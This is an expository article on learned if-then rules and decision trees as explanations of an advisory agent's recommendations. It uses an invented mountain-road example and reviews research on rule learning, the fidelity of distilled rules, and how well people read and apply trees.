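# Learned rules and decision trees as explanations of an agent's advice

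## Rules, trees and agents that advise

An advisory agent is a computer program that observes a situation and recommends an action to a person, who then decides whether to take it. Recommendation systems, tutoring programs and many digital assistants work this way. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, treat them as one family and examine what information the agent should give the person. A decades-old answer is to build the agent's decision procedure from if-then rules or a decision tree, and have the agent show the person which conditions held in the present case. For example, an agent that advises closing a road might give heavy snow and strong wind as the reason.

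*Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz, 1990) describes an agent that observes a representation of the current state and selects one of a finite set of actions. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent may receive a payoff. The agent's policy is the mapping from the observed situation to the action. An advisory agent follows the same cycle, except that it recommends the selected action to a person, the decision maker, who is free to follow or reject the advice.

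Rosenfeld and Richardson treat an explanation as the person's understanding of the agent's logic. They call a model transparent only if people can readily understand the logic it shows and that same logic makes the decision. They consider small decision trees transparent, but not deep neural networks, because nobody can understand those networks without a separate explanatory tool.

### Rules and trees

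An invented example makes the vocabulary concrete. Every morning an agent advises the manager of a road in the mountains. It observes the snow in centimetres, the wind in kilometres per hour and the warming, meaning the rise in air temperature in degrees Celsius. It can recommend closing the road, restricting traffic or opening the road. Its policy has four rules:

- **R1:** if snow is at least 30 cm and wind is at least 50 km/h, close.
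- **R2:** if snow is at least 30 cm and warming is at least 5 °C, close.
- **R3:** if snow is under 30 cm and wind is at least 50 km/h, restrict.
- **R4:** if snow is under 10 cm and wind is under 50 km/h, open.

A feature is one measured property of the situation, such as snow, wind or warming. A precondition is a test on a feature, such as "wind at least 50 km/h". A rule joins one or more preconditions with "and" and attaches an action to them. It fires when all its preconditions hold in the present case. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) formally defines a rule as a pair (*L*, *o*) of a set of tests *L* and an outcome *o*, which fires on a case *x* exactly when *x* satisfies every test in *L*.

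The four road rules form a rule set, which has no order, so several rules may fire at once. With 40 cm of snow, wind at 60 km/h and warming of 6 °C, R1 and R2 both fire, but they do not conflict because both recommend closing. Siala and colleagues call this positive overlap. In negative overlap, the firing rules disagree and the policy needs a way to break the tie. The road rules have no negative overlap, because R1 and R2 require at least 30 cm of snow while R3 and R4 require less, and R3 and R4 require opposite wind conditions.

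A rule list avoids ties by putting the rules in order. *SCARI* (2021), a paper on rule induction, explains that the first rule that covers the case determines the response. Every rule after the first therefore has an unwritten condition that no earlier rule covers the case.

Many policies also contain a default rule, which has no preconditions and applies when no other rule fires. The road agent has no default rule, and its four rules don't cover every situation. When none of them fires, the agent follows the closest matching rule, the one whose preconditions come nearest to holding by some stated measure.

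A decision tree arranges tests in a branching order. A case starts at the root, each test sends it down one branch or another, and it ends at a leaf that names an action. The tests along the way are its path. Suppose the road agent used a small tree instead of R1 to R4. The root tests whether snow is at least 30 cm. If so, the case reaches a leaf marked "close". If not, a second test checks whether wind is at least 50 km/h, with "restrict" on one side and "open" on the other. To rewrite this tree as rules, take each leaf in turn and join the tests on its path:

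- if snow is at least 30 cm, close;
- if snow is under 30 cm and wind is at least 50 km/h, restrict;
- if snow is under 30 cm and wind is under 50 km/h, open.

Every case follows exactly one path, so exactly one of these rules applies. Siala and colleagues conclude that a tree needs no tie-breaking and never uses its default rule. A tree therefore gives an answer for every morning, even one unlike any in its training data. But a tree can contain many rules. A binary tree with at most *D* tests on any path has up to 2^*D* leaves, which means up to 8 rules at depth three and 1,024 at depth ten.

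### How agents acquire them

An engineer could write the road rules by hand, or a learning algorithm can extract rules from past cases or from trial and error in a simulator.

Greedy splitting builds a tree from a table of past cases, each labelled with the right action. The method dates from 1963, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) still names two of its descendants, CART and C4.5, as the most prominent tree learners. The algorithm tries every feature and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the actions, divides the cases by that test and repeats the process on each part. It stops when all cases in a part share one action or the tree reaches a size limit. CART usually judges a test by Gini impurity, which *ACT* (2025) gives as 1 − Σ *p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of cases with action *k*. Ten mornings, five with a closure and five without, have an impurity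 of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If a test divides them into two groups of five, each with four mornings of one kind and one of the other, each group has an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. CART would prefer a test that separated the two kinds completely, because that would reduce the impurity to zero.

The procedure is greedy because it picks the best test at each step and never revises it. This makes it fast, but the resulting tree can be much larger than necessary. Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 109 real datasets and found that optimal methods produced smaller and more accurate trees on average. More data did not close the gap. Without a depth limit, greedy trees matched the accuracy of optimal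 ones but were still larger. If an agent shows its paths through the tree as reasons, an unnecessary test can add an unnecessary condition to the explanation.

A covering algorithm finds a good rule, removes the cases it covers, and looks for the next rule among the cases that remain. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck, 2023) traces the family from AQ (1969), which picks a case at random and seeks the best rule for it, to CN2 (1989), which seeks the rule that does best over all remaining cases. RIPPER (1995) adds pruning on separate data and then revisits earlier rules to see whether replacing them would reduce the error of the whole set. According to the entry *Covering Algorithm* in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining, most covering algorithms learn a separate rule set for each class, whereas CN2 learns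 rules for all classes together and produces a rule list. *RIFF* (2024), a fraud detection method, grows trees by splitting and then selects the best rules from them by covering.

As Huynh and colleagues note, a covering algorithm learns each later rule from a smaller part of the data, which is a weakness when the rules serve as explanations. If it had learned R1 first, it would have removed every morning with heavy snow and strong wind. R2 would then be based only on mornings with wind below 50 km/h, although R2 does not mention wind. They also object that a rule chosen because it covers many cases may not be the best explanation of any one of them. Their algorithm, LORD, looks for the best rule for each training case. They concede that the resulting rule set is too large to understand as a whole, but hold that its individual rules can still serve as explanations.

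Both methods need a table of cases labelled with the right action, and for many agents nobody has one. Another difficulty, described in *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025), is that what a policy does in one state influences which states it meets later. If the manager closes the road on Monday and the ploughs clear it, Tuesday's measurements depend partly on Monday's advice. A simulator can capture this dependence, but a fixed table of cases does not.

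Grefenstette and colleagues used a simulator and their system SAMUEL to evolve whole sets of rules for steering a plane away from a missile. Six sensors gave more than 25 million possible readings, and the agent chose among nine turning rates. One rule prescribed a 90-degree turn when the last turn, the time since detection, and the missile's distance, heading and speed met certain conditions. An escape earned 1,000 points, and a plane hit after *t* seconds earned 10*t*. SAMUEL kept a population of 100 rule sets with at most 32 rules each, and tested each one in simulated encounters to measure its average payoff. The better rule sets produced more offspring. Crossover divided the rules of two parents between two offspring and was designed to keep together rules that had fired in sequence during an escape. Mutation changed a condition or an action at random. This process did not guarantee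 that some rule would fit every situation, so SAMUEL also had to handle partial matches.

More recently, Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) followed the same plan in *EVOTER* and added a default rule to every evolved rule set, so that some action always results. Where trial and error would be impractical, they tested rule sets against a surrogate, a model that predicts the outcome of an action. For diabetes treatment, the surrogate was a neural network trained on about 66,000 hospital records. They then evolved 100 rule sets over 40 generations to choose among 21 treatments. The share of patients with no readmission rose from about 29% to about 49%. The improvement is encouraging, but the surrogate that predicted it classified only about 80% of test cases correctly.

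Reinforcement learning can also grow a tree directly, from the rewards an agent collects. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, start with a single leaf, which treats all situations alike. For each action *a*, a leaf stores a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward after taking *a* there, with later rewards counting for less. After each step the algorithm updates the estimate:

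*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α (*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′))

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ sets the weight of future rewards. Each leaf also keeps estimates for possible splits. The value of a split is the gain in expected reward from choosing the best action separately on each side, weighted by how often the agent visits those situations. If the best split's value exceeds a threshold, the leaf becomes a test with two new leaves. If not, the threshold falls slightly. The threshold returns to its starting value after every split, so the tree grows only when another test is expected to add enough reward.

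Roth and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared it with the Pyeatt Method, which splits a leaf when its past Q-value changes look like they come from two distributions. The table gives averages over ten trials, where rewards closer to zero are better.

| Method | Nodes in the tree | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt Method | 194.2 | −75.73 |
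| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.59 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 |

A binary tree with 7 nodes has 4 leaves, so it converts to four rules, while the Pyeatt trees convert to nearly a hundred. The smallest trees were less dependable, since one of the ten trials failed to learn a good policy, and these figures come from a single simulated task. Size alone does not explain why the small trees did better, because when Roth and colleagues limited the Pyeatt Method to about 20 nodes, its reward fell to about −102.6.

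Later methods optimise the tree more directly. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, adjust a tree's tests and leaves by policy gradient, a standard technique that shifts a policy towards actions that brought more reward than expected. Their trees average about 50 nodes. Training is delicate because changing a test near the root can reroute a large share of cases. Xiong and colleagues alternate between evaluating the current tree and solving an optimisation problem to find a better one. This requires a full model of the states and how actions lead from one to another. Other researchers train a neural network first, then distil a tree from it.

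### Two mornings on the road

By the time the manager reads the advice, the learning is over and the four rules are fixed. On morning A there are 40 cm of snow, the wind is at 60 km/h and the warming is 2 °C. R1 fires. R2 does not, because the warming falls short of 5 °C, and R3 and R4 both need less snow. The manager reads:

> Close the road, because snow is at least 30 cm (today 40 cm) and wind is at least 50 km/h (today 60 km/h).

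The explanation consists of the preconditions of R1 with the day's measurements beside them. It leaves out the warming, which R1 does not test.

On morning B there are again 40 cm of snow, but the wind is at 45 km/h and the warming is 4 °C. R1 fails by 5 km/h of wind and R2 by 1 °C. R3 and R4 fail because there is too much snow. No rule fires and there is no default rule, but the agent still has to recommend something. It needs a way to decide which rule to follow and what reason to give the manager.

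## The argument for rules, and whether the rule shown is the rule that decided

On morning A, the manager saw the preconditions of R1 as the reason for closing the road. It seems obvious that this helps. But the argument needs four premises, and each can fail separately:

1. The rule shown is the rule that produced the advice.
2. The decision maker can read the rule and apply it.
3. Its preconditions are the reason for this advice in this case.
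4. Knowing that reason helps the decision maker judge the advice.

If all four hold, the manager can use the explanation. Suppose she knows that the wind gauge has been reading too high since Sunday. When she sees that the advice to close depends on the wind, she can check the wind before she turns the traffic away.

People who prefer interpretable models usually cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, which recommends using interpretable models instead. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, such as a deep neural network. Shahrzad and colleagues similarly argue for evolving rules from the start because explanations produced after training may be inaccurate or incomplete.

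That is an objection to premise 1 in systems where a network makes the decision and a simpler model explains it. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, raise it against popular methods that approximate a black box around a single case. Users typically don't know how accurate the approximation is or how far it extends, so they cannot base a decision on it with any certainty. Siala and colleagues cast doubt on premise 3, because a rule can contain tests that the advice does not depend on. On premise 4, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, cite research by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) as evidence that text explanations can lead people to over-rely on AI.

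Premise 2 can fail even with an expert reader. Shahrzad and colleagues asked a domain expert to put their evolved diabetes rules into plain English. One rule applies when the feature "aged 60 to 70" is at least 1.2 times the feature "aged 10 to 20", where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A 65-year-old meets this condition (1 ≥ 0), and so does a 40-year-old (0 ≥ 0). Only patients aged 10 to 20 fail it (0 < 1.2). But the expert wrote that the rule applies to patients of any age except 60 to 70.

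### When the policy consists of rules

Premise 1 is easiest to satisfy when the policy itself consists of rules, because there is no second model whose output could differ from theirs. The premise holds for the path through a tree and for the first rule that fires in a list, and it held for R1 on morning A.

Rule sets that vote are harder to explain. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) attaches a coefficient to each rule. Every rule that fires adds its coefficient to the action it recommends, and the action with the highest total wins. In a version of the road agent that worked this way, one rule might recommend closing the road with a coefficient of 0.5, while two others recommend restricting traffic with 0.3 each. The agent would advise restricting traffic, by 0.6 to 0.5, although neither of the two rules for it would have outweighed the closing rule alone. Showing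 the manager either one as the rule that decided would be wrong. An accurate explanation would list all three rules with their coefficients.

Several rules commonly fire at once in such systems. Shahrzad and colleagues evolved a rule set to choose treatments for heart-failure patients and removed the rules that never fired. About four of the remaining 29 rules fired for the average patient.

Rules may also perform worse than a network. Shahrzad and colleagues tested this in two medical tasks by evolving rule sets and neural networks separately, ten times each. In the heart-failure task, the best rule sets had an average predicted death rate of 10.8%, against 10.7% for the networks, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.76). In the diabetes task, the networks did better both at preventing readmissions (*p* = 0.0012) and at improving discharge outcomes (*p* = 0.0327). Shahrzad and colleagues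 call the difference in performance barely significant, which is fair for discharge outcomes but not for readmissions.

Both comparisons again used surrogates instead of real patients. The heart failure surrogate had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.33, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so that comparison could easily miss a real difference between rules and networks.

Shahrzad and colleagues also compared their method, EVOTER, with random forests, which are hard to read because they combine many trees. On four classification datasets, the evolved rule sets were one percentage point less accurate and averaged between 5 and 61 conditions each. Using rules therefore seems to lose little accuracy when the data is a table of familiar measurements, such as snow and wind. For images, sound and free text, they accept that deep learning is often the better choice.

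### When the rules imitate a network

The owners of a network that performs well may not want to replace it. They can instead train a set of rules to imitate it (distillation) and show those rules beside its advice. The advice still comes from the network, so the manager reads a rule that played no part in producing it.

Fidelity measures how closely the imitation matches the original. If *f* is the network, *g* is the rule set and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the test cases, then

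fidelity = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*g*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ.

Suppose a network advises the road manager on 100 mornings, and a distilled rule set gives the same advice on 95 of them, so its fidelity is 95%. On the other five mornings, the manager sees a rule that would have recommended something else. The average doesn't show which mornings these are. If 90 mornings were ordinary and 10 were unusual, perhaps with rain falling on deep snow, all five disagreements could be among the unusual ones. Fidelity would then be 100% on the ordinary mornings, when the manager hardly needs an explanation, and 50% on the unusual ones.

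The software can run both models on the day's measurements and withhold the rule if their outputs differ, but this check misses cases where the models agree for different reasons. On morning A, a network might recommend closing mainly because the air is warming above 40 cm of snow, while the distilled rule cites snow and wind. This counts as a success under the fidelity formula. High fidelity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for premise 1.

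A rule can also have high fidelity without explaining anything. If the network recommends opening the road on 90 mornings out of 100, a single default rule that always recommends opening has a fidelity of 90%.

### Three medical networks

NeuroRule evolves rule sets to mimic a neural network, using the fidelity formula as the fitness measure. Kodavanti and colleagues tested it on datasets about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained a small neural network on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of each dataset, setting aside the cases with extreme values. They then evolved a population of 100 rule sets for 200 generations to match the network's outputs. For comparison, they used EVOTER to evolve rule sets directly from the true labels.

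The table shows accuracy at the 80% split, averaged over ten runs. "Ordinary" cases come from the middle of the data and "extreme" cases from the part the network never saw in training.

| Dataset | Cases | Network | EVOTER | NeuroRule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Ordinary | 100.0% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer | Extreme | 75.9% | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| Heart disease | Ordinary | 88.8% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
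| Heart disease | Extreme | 77.7% | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| Diabetes | Ordinary | 74.9% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| Diabetes | Extreme | 69.2% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, but the breast cancer results can also be used to compare fidelity on ordinary and extreme cases. On ordinary cases the network was always right, so the distilled rules agreed with it exactly when they were right, which was 94.7% of the time. On extreme cases the network was right 75.9% of the time and the rules 90.9%. The rules were therefore right and the network wrong in at least 15% of those cases, so fidelity was at most 85%. As in the road example, the rules were a worse guide to the network in unusual cases.

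Across the three datasets and three splits, the distilled rules beat the network on extreme cases in seven of nine comparisons. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules capture general principles, while the network has fitted the details of its training data. If so, this is a good reason to let the rules make the decision, but not to use them to explain the network, because whenever the rules are right and the network is wrong, the explanation does not match the advice.

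The rule sets were also very large at first. When Kodavanti and colleagues selected only for agreement with the network, the average set had between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset and split. They then added a second objective, to use as few conditions as possible, and the averages fell to between 1.5 and 13.9 with little loss of accuracy. For breast cancer at the 80% split, the average fell from 38.6 conditions to 1.5, while accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at 94.7%. Kodavanti and colleagues write that NeuroRule's sets are consistently smaller than EVOTER's, but by their own figures, this is true in only six of nine comparisons when the second objective is used.

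A person can read a rule set with one or two conditions, but the default rule handles every patient who does not meet them. That rule has no preconditions to show, so the only explanation available for those patients is that no other rule fired.

In a third experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues distilled the networks without the original data, as an outside auditor might have to. They generated random inputs within the range of each feature, recorded the network's outputs and evolved rules to match them. Accuracy on ordinary heart disease cases fell from 90.0% to 83.5% at the 80% split. Kodavanti and colleagues think the network is unreliable in regions with little training data, and that the rules reproduce its mistakes there. An explanation should reproduce the network's mistakes, so lower accuracy does not by itself mean lower fidelity. The network made no mistakes on ordinary breast cancer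 cases, so accuracy there is the same as agreement with the network, and it fell from 94.7% to 92.7%.

### Rules mined from a trained agent

Distilling an agent that acts many times in a row poses another problem, because one wrong action can ruin everything that follows. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, adapted the covering algorithm CN2 to turn a trained agent's behaviour into a rule list. They first demonstrated it on a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent has to reach the top right corner. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering one of a few muddy cells near the centre.

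In most cells, moving up and moving right are equally good. If CN2 had to reproduce an arbitrary choice between them in every cell, it would need many pointless rules. Coppens and colleagues therefore label each situation with a set of acceptable actions. An action is acceptable if the policy gives it at least 90% of the probability of the most likely action. They score a candidate rule by

(*c*/*n*) × (*a*/*c* − *A*/*n*)

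where *n* is the number of recorded situations and *c* is the number that the rule covers. The rule's action is acceptable in *A* of all situations and in *a* of those it covers. For example, a rule might cover 60 of 100 situations, with an action that is acceptable in 54 of those 60 and in 70 of the full 100. Its score is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.12. The score favours rules that cover a lot of situations and do better there than the same action would do everywhere.

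On the grid, CN2 reduced the policy to two rules: move right until you reach the right-hand edge, then move up. This is a good summary of what the agent does, but it leaves out the detour around the mud.

Coppens and colleagues then tried a level of a Mario video game. The trained agent observed a 10 by 10 grid of squares around the character and could take six actions. From 50 recorded games, CN2 produced ten rules, seven of which recommend jumping. Jumping is most often the best action, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level, so the rules scored poorly when they controlled the game. In the earlier workshop version of the paper, Coppens and colleagues also tried to match only the agent's highest-ranked action, which gave a longer list of rules with similarly poor results. They point out that rules can be accurate in general and still fail in rare but important situations.

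To repair the rules, they let the original agent play again and noted at each step which rule would have fired and whether its action matched the agent's. Each mismatch became a training example for that rule, alongside examples the rule had handled correctly. CN2 then searched for more specific versions of the rule. On the grid, the rule for moving right became six rules that steer around the mud. In the Mario game, a two-condition rule for jumping gained a seven-condition exception for moving right. Over 50 games, the repaired list scored about as well as the original agent.

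This shows that the repaired rules describe a competent policy, but not that the policy is the agent's, since two agents can earn the same score with different moves and Coppens and colleagues give no figure for fidelity. The repair also makes the list longer, and they suggest presenting it as a hierarchy with the short rules on top and the exceptions underneath. The hierarchy works as an overview of the policy, but a short rule from the top would be the wrong reason for a piece of advice whenever one of its exceptions determined that advice.

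Terra and colleagues instead generate an explanation in words, then convert it into rules to check whether it is true. Their method takes 10,000 or slightly more recorded steps from a trained agent and turns each measurement into a level such as "low" or "high". It then clusters the situations in which the agent took a given action and uses a template to put the most frequent conditions into a sentence. The method uses a language model only to translate the user's question into a database query. In one application, the agent adjusts the tilt of mobile phone antennas. If a user asks when the agent will tilt an antenna up, the system lists combinations of interference, signal strength and other measurements, joined by "or".

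To test such an explanation, Terra and colleagues turn each condition into a rule, weight it by how often the agent took the action when the condition held, and let the rules vote. They then measure fidelity, which is how often the rules match the agent, and try putting the rules in control. In balancing a pole on a cart, the rules matched the agent about 73% of the time but earned only about 17% of the task's highest reward. In a simulated moon landing, fidelity was about 41%. The rules did better at driving a car up a hill, where they matched the agent 92% of the time with each measurement divided into five levels, and completed the task in some episodes.

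In the antenna task, the more faithful rules actually performed worse:

| Policy | Agreement with the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 0.554 |
| Rules with two levels | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Rules with six levels, tuned for fidelity | 80.2% | 0.505 |

A designer who wants to replace the agent might choose the rules with two levels, while one who wants to explain it should choose those with six. Even the 80% may be too high, because Terra and colleagues measured fidelity on the same recorded steps they had used to build the explanations.

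In their test, some conditions also appeared under more than one action. If the road agent had only "low" and "high" for snow, 31 cm and 80 cm might both count as "high", and high snow could appear as a reason both for restricting traffic and for closing the road. With two levels, the average explanation had 14.8 conditions, and 2.9 conditions appeared under several actions. With seven levels, the duplicates fell to 0.3, but the average explanation grew to 20.6 conditions.

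### Trees that hand over some cases

Schwartz and colleagues use a partially interpretable tree in which each leaf either gives an answer or defers the case to a black box. The tree does not imitate the black box, so when it answers, the path shown is the path that produced the answer, and there is no fidelity to estimate.

The share of cases that the tree defers is its uncoverage. Deferring more cases usually makes the whole system more accurate but leaves more people without a rule. Schwartz and colleagues balance the two by minimising

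error rate + λ × uncoverage

where λ is the price of leaving a case without a rule. If the tree's tests are already fixed, each leaf can be settled separately. It should defer if the black box's errors on its cases, plus λ for each case, come to less than the errors of the leaf's own best answer.

Suppose 40 past mornings reach one leaf of a road tree. The leaf's answer, "close", would have been wrong on 10 of them, and the black box on 4. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for deferring to the black box is 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the leaf defers. With λ = 0.2, the penalty rises to 12 and the leaf keeps its answer. The designer then accepts six more errors to get a readable rule on all 40 mornings.

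Schwartz and colleagues compared this simple conversion of an ordinary CART tree with two methods that consider deferral while they build the tree, one of them an exact search. The three methods' average error rates over 15 real datasets differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. A designer who already has a tree can therefore often convert it instead of growing a new one.

The tree can defer many cases, though. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, a tree with up to eight tests per path matched the accuracy of a model that used a neural network for its final step. It gave its own answer for 57% of the data and deferred the other 43%. If the road agent worked this way, the manager could still read the path to the deferring leaf and see why the tree had passed the case on, but she would not learn why the black box recommended closing the road. A leaf defers where it would make many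 more errors than the black box, so she would lose the rule on the mornings when a few simple conditions are a poor guide to what she should do.

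## Whether people can read and apply a rule or a tree

Premise 2 requires that the decision maker can read and apply the rule. Researchers usually test this by asking people to predict what a model will do. A model is simulatable to the extent that a person can work out by hand what it will recommend for a given case. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) measures simulatability with two tasks. In forward simulation, the person sees a case and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person has to change one feature so that the output changes.

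On morning A, the forward task is easy. The manager compares 40 cm with 30 cm and 60 km/h with 50 km/h, and concludes that R1 recommends closing the road. The counterfactual task is harder because she can't work out the answer from R1 alone. If the wind dropped to 45 km/h, R1 would no longer fire, and the advice would depend on the other rules and on what the agent does when none of them fires. Being able to read one rule therefore falls well short of understanding the whole policy.

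Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations that only identify the features a system used from those that also describe how it used them. They put decision trees in the second group. The manager cannot simulate the agent if she knows only that its advice depends on the wind. She also needs to know the threshold of 50 km/h.

Many studies also ask people how clear or useful they found an explanation. These ratings matter because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but the ratings are a poor substitute for a prediction test.

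### Trees compared with networks, text and programs

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network. For each policy, the participants predicted the agent's action in five sample states, then rated the policy as a decision aid. They rated both the tree and the list well above the network, and finished faster with them (*p* < 0.0001 for each comparison).

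Silva and colleagues made the network's arithmetic much easier for the comparison by reducing its weights to two possible values and removing its activation functions. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task. The study is good evidence that people find small trees and lists quicker and more pleasant to use than even a simplified network. It is only weak evidence that people read the trees and lists correctly, because the main results cover ratings and times, not how many predictions were right.

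Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, did count correct predictions. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each participant watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options. They then repeated the four predictions with an explanation of the car's policy in one of four formats:

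- a decision tree;
- a description of the tree in ordinary text;
- a modified text with simpler wording and indentation;
- a program made of if-else statements.

With the explanation in front of them, people who had the tree answered more questions correctly than people who had either text. The estimated differences were about 1.3 answers out of four for the modified text and 1.1 for the ordinary text. Tambwekar and colleagues also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

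score = Σ *c*δ (with explanation) − Σ *c*δ (without explanation)

Here *c* is the participant's confidence in an answer, from 0.2 to 1, and δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who moves from a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a correct one with confidence 0.8 gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points. On this measure, trees scored about 2.5 points higher than the modified text, and programs about 1.4 points higher.

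Yet participants rated the modified text, one of the two formats they predicted worst with, as more useful than either the tree or the program. This is the clearest evidence that people can like a format without being able to apply it well. A designer who chose the format by survey would have picked the modified text.

The advantage of trees also depended on the reader's computing experience. Participants with little experience scored higher on prediction with the modified text than with the tree or the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference.

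The car's policy depended on the positions and speeds of nearby cars, which participants had to judge from a video before they could apply any test. Some wrong predictions may therefore come from misjudging a distance rather than misreading the tree. The road manager doesn't have this problem, because the road agent prints the day's measurements beside the preconditions.

### Rules compared with weights

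The main alternative to rules for explaining decisions based on a table of measurements is a list of weights. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and compares the total with zero. For instance, a road agent might calculate 2 × snow + 1 × wind − 100 and recommend closing the road if the result is positive. On morning A the result is 80 + 60 − 100 = 40, so it recommends closing the road.

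Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud while using two kinds of explanation, a decision tree and a set of feature weights. With the tree, students started at the root and followed the tests one by one. With the weights, some did rough arithmetic, while others only judged whether the features with large positive or negative weights looked high or low. When the tree was hidden, students tried to retrace it from memory and sometimes recalled the wrong feature or threshold. One student compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct threshold, 0.72.

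In the main experiment, 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify either wines or mushrooms from six features. They saw a tree with two or three levels, a set of three or six weights, or a mixture of both. Each person made 40 forward predictions and then 40 counterfactual changes, some with the explanation visible and some without. Random guessing would get half of the forward predictions right.

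Participants predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine when they could see the tree, and 63.9% of the time in both tasks when they couldn't. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. People did better with a visible tree than with visible weights for mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%), but for wine, those who had learned the weights did better from memory than those who had learned the tree (72.3% against 63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data contains more nonlinear relationships, which suit a tree, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

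These percentages understate how well people read the tree, because the tree only imitated the network. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose the cases so that the two agreed 90% of the time. There were just two possible outputs, so a person who misread the tree in a case where it was wrong would still match the network. If *q* is the share of cases in which people work out the tree's output correctly, and misreadings are equally common in both kinds of case, then

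agreement with the network = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

An agreement of 78.7% gives a *q* of about 86%, and 74.8% gives 81%. So even with a tree of at most three levels on the screen, people got its answer wrong in roughly one case in six. These were the better readers, since another 300 people were excluded for failing a comprehension check.

The counterfactual task was much harder. For wine, participants with weights changed the network's output in 43.6% of trials, and those with the tree in only 26.8%. For mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly. Part of the tree's failure on wine falls under premise 1. People with the tree tended to move a value only a little, probably because they remembered the threshold and stopped just past it. If the network's boundary lies further away, such a small change alters the tree's output but not the network's. When the tree makes the decision instead,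 crossing a threshold sends the case down another branch.

To explain these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated reader called CoXAM. It stores each part of an explanation as a separate item in memory. The strength of an item at a given moment is

*A* = ln(Σ Δ*t*ⱼ^−0.5) − *m* + noise

where Δ*t*ⱼ is the time since the *j*th use of the item and *m* counts the mismatches between the item and what the reader is trying to recall. Frequent and recent use strengthens an item, and recall fails if *A* is below a threshold. The simulated reader then chooses a strategy, such as following the tree or doing rough arithmetic, by weighing the expected accuracy against the time it takes.

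In this model, a path with three tests has ten items to remember: a feature, a threshold and a branch for each test, plus the label at the leaf. If a person recalled each item with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, they would recall the whole path 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. A person who forgets one weight can still add up the rest, but if they forget a test near the root, they don't know where to go next. This would explain why hiding the tree did much more damage than hiding the weights.

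The CoXAM model reproduced participants' average forward accuracy in 12 conditions to within about two percentage points. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues had tuned it to each participant's answers in those same trials, so the fit doesn't show that it can predict how new people would read a new tree. A much simpler model, in which people follow the tree with occasional random slips, did slightly better on the mushroom rules once the comparison penalised CoXAM for its extra parameters.

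For an advisory agent, the results with the explanation visible are the most relevant, because the manager sees the rule whenever she receives advice. Remembering the rule matters more if she has to predict the agent's advice away from the screen, for example when planning tomorrow's ploughing shifts.

### Where reading breaks down

Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested decision tables, trees and written rules, and found that people did best with tables. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a model's format and complexity can affect users' accuracy, speed and confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) found that people answered questions about unordered rule sets faster and more accurately than questions about rule lists. This makes sense because a reader can use the fifth rule in a list only after checking that the first four don't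 apply.

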